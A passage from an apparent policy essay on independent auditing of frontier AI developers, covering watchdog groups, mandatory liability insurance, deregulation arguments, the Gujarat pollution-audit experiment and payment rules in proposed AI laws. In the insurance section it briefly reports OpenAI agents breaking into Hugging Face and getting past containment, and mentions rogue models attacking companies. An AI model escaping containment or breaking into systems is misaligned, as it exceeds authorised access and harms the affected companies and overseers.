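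Even if it worked quickly, the Act would fall well short of tripartism. Researchers get data but cannot take part in the Commission's negotiations with a platform. Peers (2026) observes in *Digital Services Act* that the courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can sue platforms for breaking the Act. Regulators also decide who may see internal data, so a captured regulator could keep out the researchers most likely to expose it. There is no evidence that this has happened, and new procedures are often slow even without capture.

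The EU may change the rules in its Digital Services Act. On December 4, 2026, the European Commission opened a six-week consultation on the Act, including what role outside groups should have in enforcing it (Scott, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, 2026).

### Money, zeal and weakness

Watchdogs need money, and every source has drawbacks. AI companies already fund many academics, and private donors have their own priorities. Ayres and Braithwaite want public funding because the weaker side can't otherwise afford its own experts, but a group that depends on government grants may hesitate to criticise the government. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a solution by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter. Every citizen would get a voucher to give to a group of their choice, and the state would pay the group its value, so a minister could not punish a critical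 group by cutting its grant. Raji and colleagues favour paying auditors from a central fund.

Even a well-respected group has limited resources. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations, which Braithwaite led for a time, could sit on only about 50 standards committees at once.

Companies worry more about zealous watchdogs, since a group may attract more donations by fighting a developer than by reaching a sensible agreement with it. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups makes this worse, because a group that can't see whether a company is cooperating does best to attack it regardless. A group with information and a seat at the negotiating table has something to lose by attacking a company that cooperates.

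They also argue that a demanding group can bring the outcome closer to the law. Suppose the law requires 100 hours of safety tests, a developer offers 60, and the regulator settles for 80. A group that demands 140 hours could raise the settlement to 100. If the regulator settles halfway between the developer's offer and the group's demand, the result would be further from the law than before only if the group demanded more than 180 hours. This argument depends on a clear legal requirement, and AI law has few. Where the law only asks for "acceptable" risk, nobody can say which side is overreaching.

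The evidence on zeal is limited. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found that it prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

Other studies suggest weakness is the more common problem. Joseph Rees studied American workplaces where joint committees of workers and managers took over much of the safety inspection. The committees usually agreed on a solution at once, but when they didn't, managers sometimes announced a decision and the workers gave in. In Australia, most elected safety representatives never started enforcement action against their employer. A small charity facing OpenAI's lawyers could easily behave the same way.

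*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence, and doubts that giving such groups regulatory powers would serve the general welfare. This is a fair objection to giving a single group a permanent seat, because people want many different things from AI regulation, and a group that cares only about catastrophes might trade away privacy to get more safety tests. The objection is weaker when many groups can see information and publish what they find, since none of them could bind the public to a bargain.

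### Legal threats to researchers

A watchdog that has no contract with a company also lacks its permission to investigate, and can face legal threats for doing so. Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch over its study of the platform's algorithm, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. The researcher Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin have joined the ACLU in opposing the use of American anti-hacking law to block audits that collect data automatically. A company can stop research without winning in court, because a university may tell its staff to give up as soon as the first legal letter arrives.

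These cases concern social media and face recognition, but researchers who study chatbots run a similar risk. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they have to ask it to, and their requests look just like a criminal's. A developer has good reason to close accounts that send such requests, but without an agreed way to tell researchers from criminals, it will also shut out the people testing its safeguards.

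Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could limit when an auditor is legally liable. Accredited auditors would be protected if they followed the rules, and would lose their accreditation if they sold a company's secrets to a competitor. Accreditation is a reasonable requirement for groups that want to see confidential records, but it would be a mistake to require it of everyone. A student who notices that a public chatbot gives worse medical advice to women shouldn't need a board's approval to say so, and legal protection for research on public products should also cover people without accreditation.

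Watchdogs can also go to court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups obtained access to Facebook's advertising system through a legal settlement. They had evidence of discrimination before they saw any internal data, because the harm was visible from outside. A model that could help someone make a weapon may show no visible harm until somebody uses it that way, so a watchdog would need access before it had grounds to sue.

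## The case for insurers, and the case for less regulation

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would then assess their models, and would lose its own money if it wrongly cleared a dangerous one. A hired verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee, and a charity would lose little except its reputation.

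Other critics of mandatory audits oppose any new regime because they expect the leading developers to capture it. They would rather rely on existing laws.

### An examiner with its own money at stake

Liability insurance pays the compensation a policyholder owes people it has harmed. Under Weil's plan, an insurer would take over the IVO's work. It would assess a developer to set a price, monitor it while the policy ran, and could refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO or pay an outside firm to do the assessment. The insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment.

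The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Neither task takes expertise in AI, so officials would depend less on what developers tell them. Developers could still lobby for a low minimum, but voters can follow an argument about a dollar figure more easily than one about the wording of a safety standard. Insurers, who have money to spend on lobbying, might also oppose the developers. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter regulation of their own customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

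Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history is a better argument for insurance. The laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the tests are still rigorous because a faulty appliance would usually hurt the people who bought it. A rogue AI model might attack a company that had never bought it, so customers have less reason to insist on safety. He sees a closer parallel in car insurance, where the insurers who pay for accidents fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

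Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's monitoring and differences in premiums outweigh this effect. That is most likely when companies already take too little care, as he thinks frontier developers do, partly because they are racing for market share and have overconfident founders. An insurer can limit moral hazard by making the developer pay part of every loss.

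### A premium for a careless developer

All the numbers in this example are invented except the $300 million cap. A careless developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. The insurer charges its expected claims plus 25 percent for costs and profit.

| | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, full cover | $20 million | $5 million |
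| Premium, full cover | $25 million | $6.25 million |
| Expected claims, cover capped at $300 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Premium, cover capped at $300 million | $7.5 million | $1.9 million |

With full cover, the careless developer could save almost $19 million a year by becoming careful. If the necessary precautions cost $10 million, it should take them. The insurer also has good reason to find out which kind of developer it is insuring, because if it mistook the careless one for the careful one, it would charge $6.25 million for a policy with expected claims of $20 million.

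The cap weakens both incentives. The saving on premiums falls to less than $6 million, which no longer covers the cost of the precautions. A rich developer might still take them, because it would have to pay the other $700 million itself, but a developer that would go bankrupt has less reason to. The insurer's expected loss from misjudging the developer falls from nearly $14 million to about $4 million, so it might skip a thorough inspection that cost $5 million.

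Real caps on insurance cover are about this low. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while specialist AI policies for other businesses stop at $25 million to $50 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

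### Losses too large to insure

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $50 billion can't lose more than that, so it would count only $5 million a year in expected losses. The other 95 percent of the expected harm would have no effect on the premium, however well the insurer understood it.

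Weil accepts this, writing that for such extreme risks insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". He would therefore make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. So mandatory insurance could replace hired auditors for moderately large harms, but someone other than the insurer would still need to examine the worst risks.

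He adds that the precautions that prevent insurable losses often prevent catastrophes too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past containment that would also matter in a far worse incident. This argument is persuasive for security and containment but less so for biological weapons, because a model could make years of harmless, insured mistakes without anyone learning whether it could help someone start a pandemic.

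Several proposals would cover larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys its own insurance, all operators contribute after a serious accident at any one of them, and the federal government backs both layers. According to CSIS, a group of insurers and researchers that included Anthropic and OpenAI staff sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that sharing the cost of accidents would give developers a reason to monitor one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another option, a catastrophe bond. The developer would pay investors a regular return, and they would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. Trout (2024) proposed compulsory government cover, but acknowledged that even a government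 could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

Trout now prefers a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would bar developers from relying on a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because no outsider's money would be at risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. A single insurer could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. On the Institute for Law & AI's blog, Trout compares this to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and so gains whenever any house becomes less likely to spread a fire.

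*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and a third co-author, recommends a mutual that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Members would want to restrain the most reckless among them, because they would share its losses. But they would have less reason to adopt expensive standards that bound them all, especially against disasters too big for the mutual to pay for. If insurance were compulsory, a mutual run by the leading developers could also keep out a new rival by refusing to cover it.

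### Do insurers know enough to set a price?

An insurer has a strong reason to find out how dangerous a model is, but it may not be able to. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests that insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones. A false answer from an Air Canada chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while other AI claims have run to hundreds of millions or more. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, so an insurer can't rely on most of its customers going without a claim in a given year.

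Frontier models are even harder to judge when developers restrict access to them. Because Anthropic limited access to Mythos, underwriters (the people who decide what an insurer will cover) could not examine a model that might cause them large losses.

Many insurers have responded by avoiding AI risks. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Even if a law required a developer to carry insurance, it couldn't easily make insurers sell it. If no insurer offered the required cover, the government would have to stop the developer's work, lower the minimum or provide the cover itself, and the developer would lobby hard for one of the last two.

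Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest precedent, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that it did little to improve security. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and reward companies for using them. Instead, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They sent out long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor login even if it had forgotten to enable it on old accounts. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

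Competition weakened the checks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers kept using questionnaires because more accurate assessments would annoy clients. Some of the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims sued. An insurer that pays when its client loses a lawsuit can save money by preventing the harm or by making it harder to prove.

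Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which would reward developers for being easier to inspect. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, and expect a market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right that insurers will sell policies, but the cyber market grew for two decades without improving security much, so a thriving AI insurance market would not prove that Weil's plan was working.

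CSIS concludes that insurers need licensed IVOs to supply the information they lack. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, paid for the analysis, but the conclusion is sensible. Insurers' money and verifiers' access could complement each other, particularly if the insurer chose the verifier, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose their own. The law would have to give the insurer's verifier the same right to see unredacted records that the July FRONTIER Act gave IVOs, because without it the insurer would have to guess at the risk it was covering.

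### Fewer powers to capture

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety laws are themselves likely to produce capture. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers liked the bans because they shut down legal competition. In R Street's version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and leading AI developers are the bootleggers. The campaigners may be completely sincere, but their warnings make strict rules respectable, and the developers then help write the details because officials know too little to do it alone.

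R Street's evidence is mostly about companies' motive for regulatory capture. It cites research in which the lead in generative AI has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80 percent since 2023. A company in a market this competitive would gain a lot from a law that slowed its rivals. This makes capture plausible, but R Street gives no example of an AI safety law that has kept a competitor out.

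There is better evidence that developers want to help write the rules. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had given American legislators its own draft of an AI safety law. A company's draft can serve the public, but it gives the company an early say in what everyone else will discuss.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly for leaving most problems with new technology to the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which judges can adapt case by case. He draws on the history of inventions from the printing press to video games, which people greeted with wonder, then fear, and then demands for new laws. Dickinson thinks such laws tend to protect established companies, because a few firms gain a great deal from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to fight it.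 Lawmakers also can't foresee how a technology will develop, and agencies are slow to correct outdated rules.

The history is a useful warning against panic, but it relies heavily on examples like novels, comic books and films, which turned out to be fairly harmless. Aircraft and steam boilers would be less reassuring examples. The two sides disagree mainly about which group AI belongs in.

### Compliance costs as a barrier to entry

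The fixed cost of an audit, like that of a licence in Stigler's theory, is harder for a small company to bear. The trade group NetChoice warns that conflicting state laws would be a nightmare for "little tech" in particular.

However, most audit proposals for frontier AI exempt small companies. The July FRONTIER Act required compliance audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Three annual audits at $5 million each would add at most 1.5 percent to that spending. A Lawfare article on industry self-regulation similarly argues that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with that of frontier-scale computing.

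R Street's argument is stronger against laws that require approval before a release, as the MONITOR Act would. A challenger that had to wait three months for permission could lose its lead over an established rival, and losing that lead would cost it far more than an audit. Mandatory insurance could also be a barrier, since insurers unsure of the risk would probably charge more to a new developer with no safety record.

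The industry has other objections to audits. In June 2026 NetChoice welcomed the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act but criticised its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing duties, which it said could endanger "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". "Entrepreneurs" is a loose description of the companies covered, since Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the duties applied to frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million. But a leak could hurt a large company too, and each extra person who sees a secret makes a leak more likely.

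Two union leaders called the same draft a "giveaway to the AI industry", partly because it would have blocked state laws. NetChoice liked the draft for creating a single federal standard. A bill can impose audits on developers and also free them from stricter rules elsewhere, so a company might accept the audits in exchange for that relief.

### Relying on the courts

Supporters of less regulation would rely on existing law to deal with harm caused by AI companies. Adam Thierer of R Street told Congress that AI is already subject to the common law and to laws on deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and defective products. The Trump administration has taken a similar position. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability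 law would work better than new rules.

Courts are less prone to capture than agencies. A judge who hears one AI case among many other kinds has no long relationship with the developer and probably no hope of a job there. The court can also order the company to hand over documents that it would not have shown a regulator voluntarily.

But the law has to make the developer liable first. Eastland's legal experts say there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer must be. An essay in the magazine Noema explains that victims generally have to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few such precautions exist for frontier AI. Many cases also end in private settlements, which tell the public little about what went wrong.

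This is a problem for Weil's plan as well. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report for California's governor, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If developers rarely lose in court, their insurers will pay few claims and have little reason to inspect them. And a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing just enough to bankrupt it.

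Companies can lobby to weaken liability law too. NetChoice praised the June draft for not "imposing unfair liability on platforms or developers", and in 2025 it supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. These positions and its objections to audits would together leave developers with very little oversight. Most of the policy experts in the interview study feared weak or missing rules more than rules that keep rivals out. Giving agencies fewer powers does not reduce that danger, and may be what a company hoping to avoid regulation would ask for.

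R Street and Dickinson's case would be stronger if legislators strengthened liability whenever they decided against audits. California's legislature tried to strengthen liability in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure and caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

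## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Unlike an insurer, an auditor hired by the developer is more likely to lose money by being strict than by being lenient. The Illinois law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Nobody has tested how this affects AI audits. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists changed how auditors were assigned and paid, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

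### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to check whether those readings were accurate.

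The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report. The regulator was also willing to punish factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories in the study. But it had about 20,000 factories to watch, and its staff only skimmed the audits because they assumed the readings were unreliable.

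Audit prices suggested they were right. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480), while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By lottery, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 got a new one, which differed in four ways:

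- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- The auditor's money came from a central pool instead of the factory. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

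### What the four changes achieved

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting it. For dust and soot in chimney gases, the auditors had reported only 7 percent of these factories as over the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 percent over it. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose plausible ones that wouldn't attract attention. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks.

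Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29 percent of readings. Under the new system, that share fell by roughly 80 percent, to about 5 percent. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. These firms all had certificates, but whether they told the truth depended on who had hired them and who was checking. This suggests that licensing only people of good character would not solve the problem.

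Factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. This drop is modest compared with the large differences between factories, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference in averages. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

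Only the worst polluters cleaned up, because the others had little to fear from an honest report that the regulator was unlikely to act on. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70 percent of the time. For factories less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

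### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new system got all four. There were too few factories to test each change alone, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would have worked without the others. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could simply keep the extra money. Re-checks would do less good if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business.

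Two comparisons suggest that checking auditors' work matters as well as choosing them independently. Under the new system, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, but it did not jump under the old system. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system factories after a surprise re-check at one of them. Neither comparison was part of the random design, so something else could have caused the changes. The experiment also did not test the effect of a law that only took the choice of auditor away from developers and changed nothing else.

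### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big agencies earned their fees from the companies and banks whose bonds they rated, and they gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. So at least some people at the agency understood the risk better than its customers did, which weakens the possible defence that everybody misjudged the housing market.

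Another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This was not an experiment, and companies that bring in a lot of business may also be harder to rate. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if agencies were trying to please their best customers.

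In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would receive their fees upfront. An agency could then give a poor rating without losing that fee. But a company could still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

### Company accounts before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial auditing had a similar scandal a few years earlier. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the auditor ignored signs of fraud rather than upset such a valuable client. They add that research on financial auditing has found these incentives systematically bias auditors in management's favour.

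Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited and set up a separate body to inspect the auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out, and companies kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

This makes Sarbanes-Oxley a poor test of whether payment matters. If company accounts have become more reliable since 2002, the inspections or the limits on consulting may be the reason. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly, and of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Congress did not try such a reform even after Enron collapsed, so a legislator who wants one for AI should expect opposition.

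The best argument for letting clients choose their auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect. A large, well-known firm with many clients might resist pressure from one to keep the trust of the others. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have better incentives in markets with few competitors, and in Gujarat they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But Arthur Andersen was one of the most famous firms in accounting, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts. The researchers conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable.

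### Payment clauses in AI laws

Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest. The firm's summary of the law does not mention a ban on financial ties between auditor and developer, or on fees that depend on the result. Developers may be able to follow a federal standard instead, but only if it also requires independent audits, so Congress's rules on conflicts of interest could govern some Illinois audits.

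The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives is stricter about the annual compliance auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not let the findings affect whether or how much it pays the auditor. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts of interest they have.

These rules are useful, but they address only part of what went wrong in Gujarat, where factories could pick lenient auditors and refuse to pay for bad reports. The bill would forbid companies from withholding payment over a bad report, but it would still let them pick a lenient auditor. Suppose an auditor charges $5 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years. Its first fee is safe whatever it reports, but a harsh report could cost it $45 million in fees over the next nine years.

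The bill also doesn't expressly ban auditors from consulting for the developers they audit. An audit firm could help a developer design its safety controls one year and audit them the next, unless a court decided that consulting fees counted as a financial interest. Enron's example suggests that Congress should make the ban explicit. Staff may have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many people with the skills to assess AI will have worked for a developer, and may own shares in it that they can't yet sell. The bill would make the auditor disclose this but would not clearly stop such staff from working on the audit.

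For IVOs, the bill leaves most of these questions to the Under Secretary of Commerce. It does not explicitly ban paying an IVO by results. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". It would also have to report where its money comes from and certify in each assessment that it has no conflicts of interest. Yet most of its money would probably come from AI developers. The Under Secretary could write rules strong enough to deal with this, perhaps by limiting how much of an IVO's income can come from one client. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on how independent the IVOs were in practice. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but finds that truly independent verification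 is still missing.

The voluntary agreement between the White House and six AI companies has the weakest rules. The companies promised independent audits in September 2026, but Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that a court could enforce little of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors, but the complaint is correct. A company could keep its promise with anything from a thorough investigation to an informal conversation.

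Stan reports that the companies also aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by the end of January 2027. If that committee also chose the auditor, the executives responsible for the safety work would not be hiring the person who judged it. But the committee would still be part of the company, and a scandal would hurt its members too.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want to stop developers from paying their assessors directly. Under their plan, developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show experience in testing AI and good security of their own, and would move to a different developer after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and developers that retaliated would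 face sanctions.

Each developer would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. If five developers each spent $40 billion, the fund would receive

5 × $40 billion × 0.0005 = $100 million a year.

That would more than cover the $75 million cost of the public inspectorate in the earlier example, with its 150 well-paid inspectors, so lack of money is not the obstacle.

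The plan's weakness is that it depends on the developers' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Without a law, a developer unhappy with its assessor could stop contributing. Developers would also have an incentive to capture the fund, because a developer with friends on the fund's board could influence every future choice of assessor. A compulsory levy would solve the first problem. The July FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay a fee to cover the cost of their registration, and Congress could extend that fee to pay for audits.

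### Assigning auditors by lottery

A government could also assign the auditors itself. The EU's AI Office already has the power to appoint independent experts to test a model. But officials could deliberately choose a biased auditor. The Pentagon, for example, might have wanted an unfriendly auditor sent to Anthropic during their dispute, and a captured agency might send a friendly one. A public lottery among qualified auditors, as in Gujarat, would give both the developer and the government much less influence over the choice, though they could still fight over who qualified.

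The table compares these designs with the Gujarat experiment. The FRONTIER Act entries refer to the July version.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Random re-checks | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Lottery | Central pool, at a flat rate | 20 percent of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | None in Wilson Sonsini's summary | None in Wilson Sonsini's summary |
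| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | No, but an official can order a repeat | No, but poor work can cost the licence |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund | Not in the plan | Not in the plan |
| State lottery | Lottery | Developer, unless the law adds a levy | Only if the law adds them | Only if the law adds it |

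The pooled fund comes closest. It would make the first two changes, though its managers would choose assessors rather than assign them by lot. The FRONTIER Act includes parts of the package. Its ban on results-based pay serves part of the purpose of a flat fee, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings. But the July text doesn't require a different IVO to do the new assessment, and a check ordered only when an official is already suspicious is easier to avoid than a random one.

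A legislature could combine these measures by charging developers a levy, drawing each developer's auditor by lot from a licensed list, and paying another body to repeat part of the work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the re-checks could not compete for the same factories' audits, so they did not need to please those factories to win business. Universities or government testers could re-check AI audits.

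### From 473 factories to five developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The most obvious difference is scale, since there are only about five frontier developers. Re-checking one developer in five would mean one re-check a year, and the other four would learn that they had not been chosen. Re-checking part of every audit would be better. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer kept 100 specific promises, and ten of those confirmations are false. If a second examiner re-checks 20 of the 100 at random, the chance of missing all ten false ones is about 10 percent.

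Assigning auditors by lottery also requires enough eligible firms. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join than the experiment could use. But suppose only three firms are licensed to assess five frontier developers. If one firm helped a developer design its security and another employs several of that developer's former engineers, who still own shares in it, only the third can take the job, and the assignment is no longer random. The three firms would also repeatedly audit the same developers, and an auditor who didn't need to worry about being rehired might still hope for a job at one of them.

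A frontier developer is also harder to understand than a textile factory. An auditor might need months to learn how it trains and tests its models, and a yearly lottery would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend a lot to learn about a client. Three years might be a reasonable compromise for AI, which would give the auditor time to learn the job without making the relationship permanent.

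Accuracy is much easier to reward when a question has a factual answer. Two people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and two compliance auditors should agree on whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model. But whether a developer's precautions are good enough is partly a matter of opinion. An auditor paid a bonus for agreeing with a second examiner might try to guess the examiner's view instead of giving its own. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits compliance audits better than adequacy assessments, at least until there are better ways to measure risk.

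For honest reports to make a difference, a regulator must also act on them, as Gujarat's did against the dirtiest factories. The July FRONTIER Act is weaker on enforcement because it has no fine for an inadequate safety programme.

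## Can auditors see enough while trade secrets stay protected?

The auditors in Gujarat could climb a factory's chimney and measure its emissions. An auditor of a frontier developer can measure little until the developer grants access to its systems, which hold trade secrets and test results that could help a criminal.

Giving auditors access to sensitive information is easier than deciding how much of it to show the officials, customers and voters who have to take the auditor's word for the rest. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show such information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems.

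### From a chat window to the company's files

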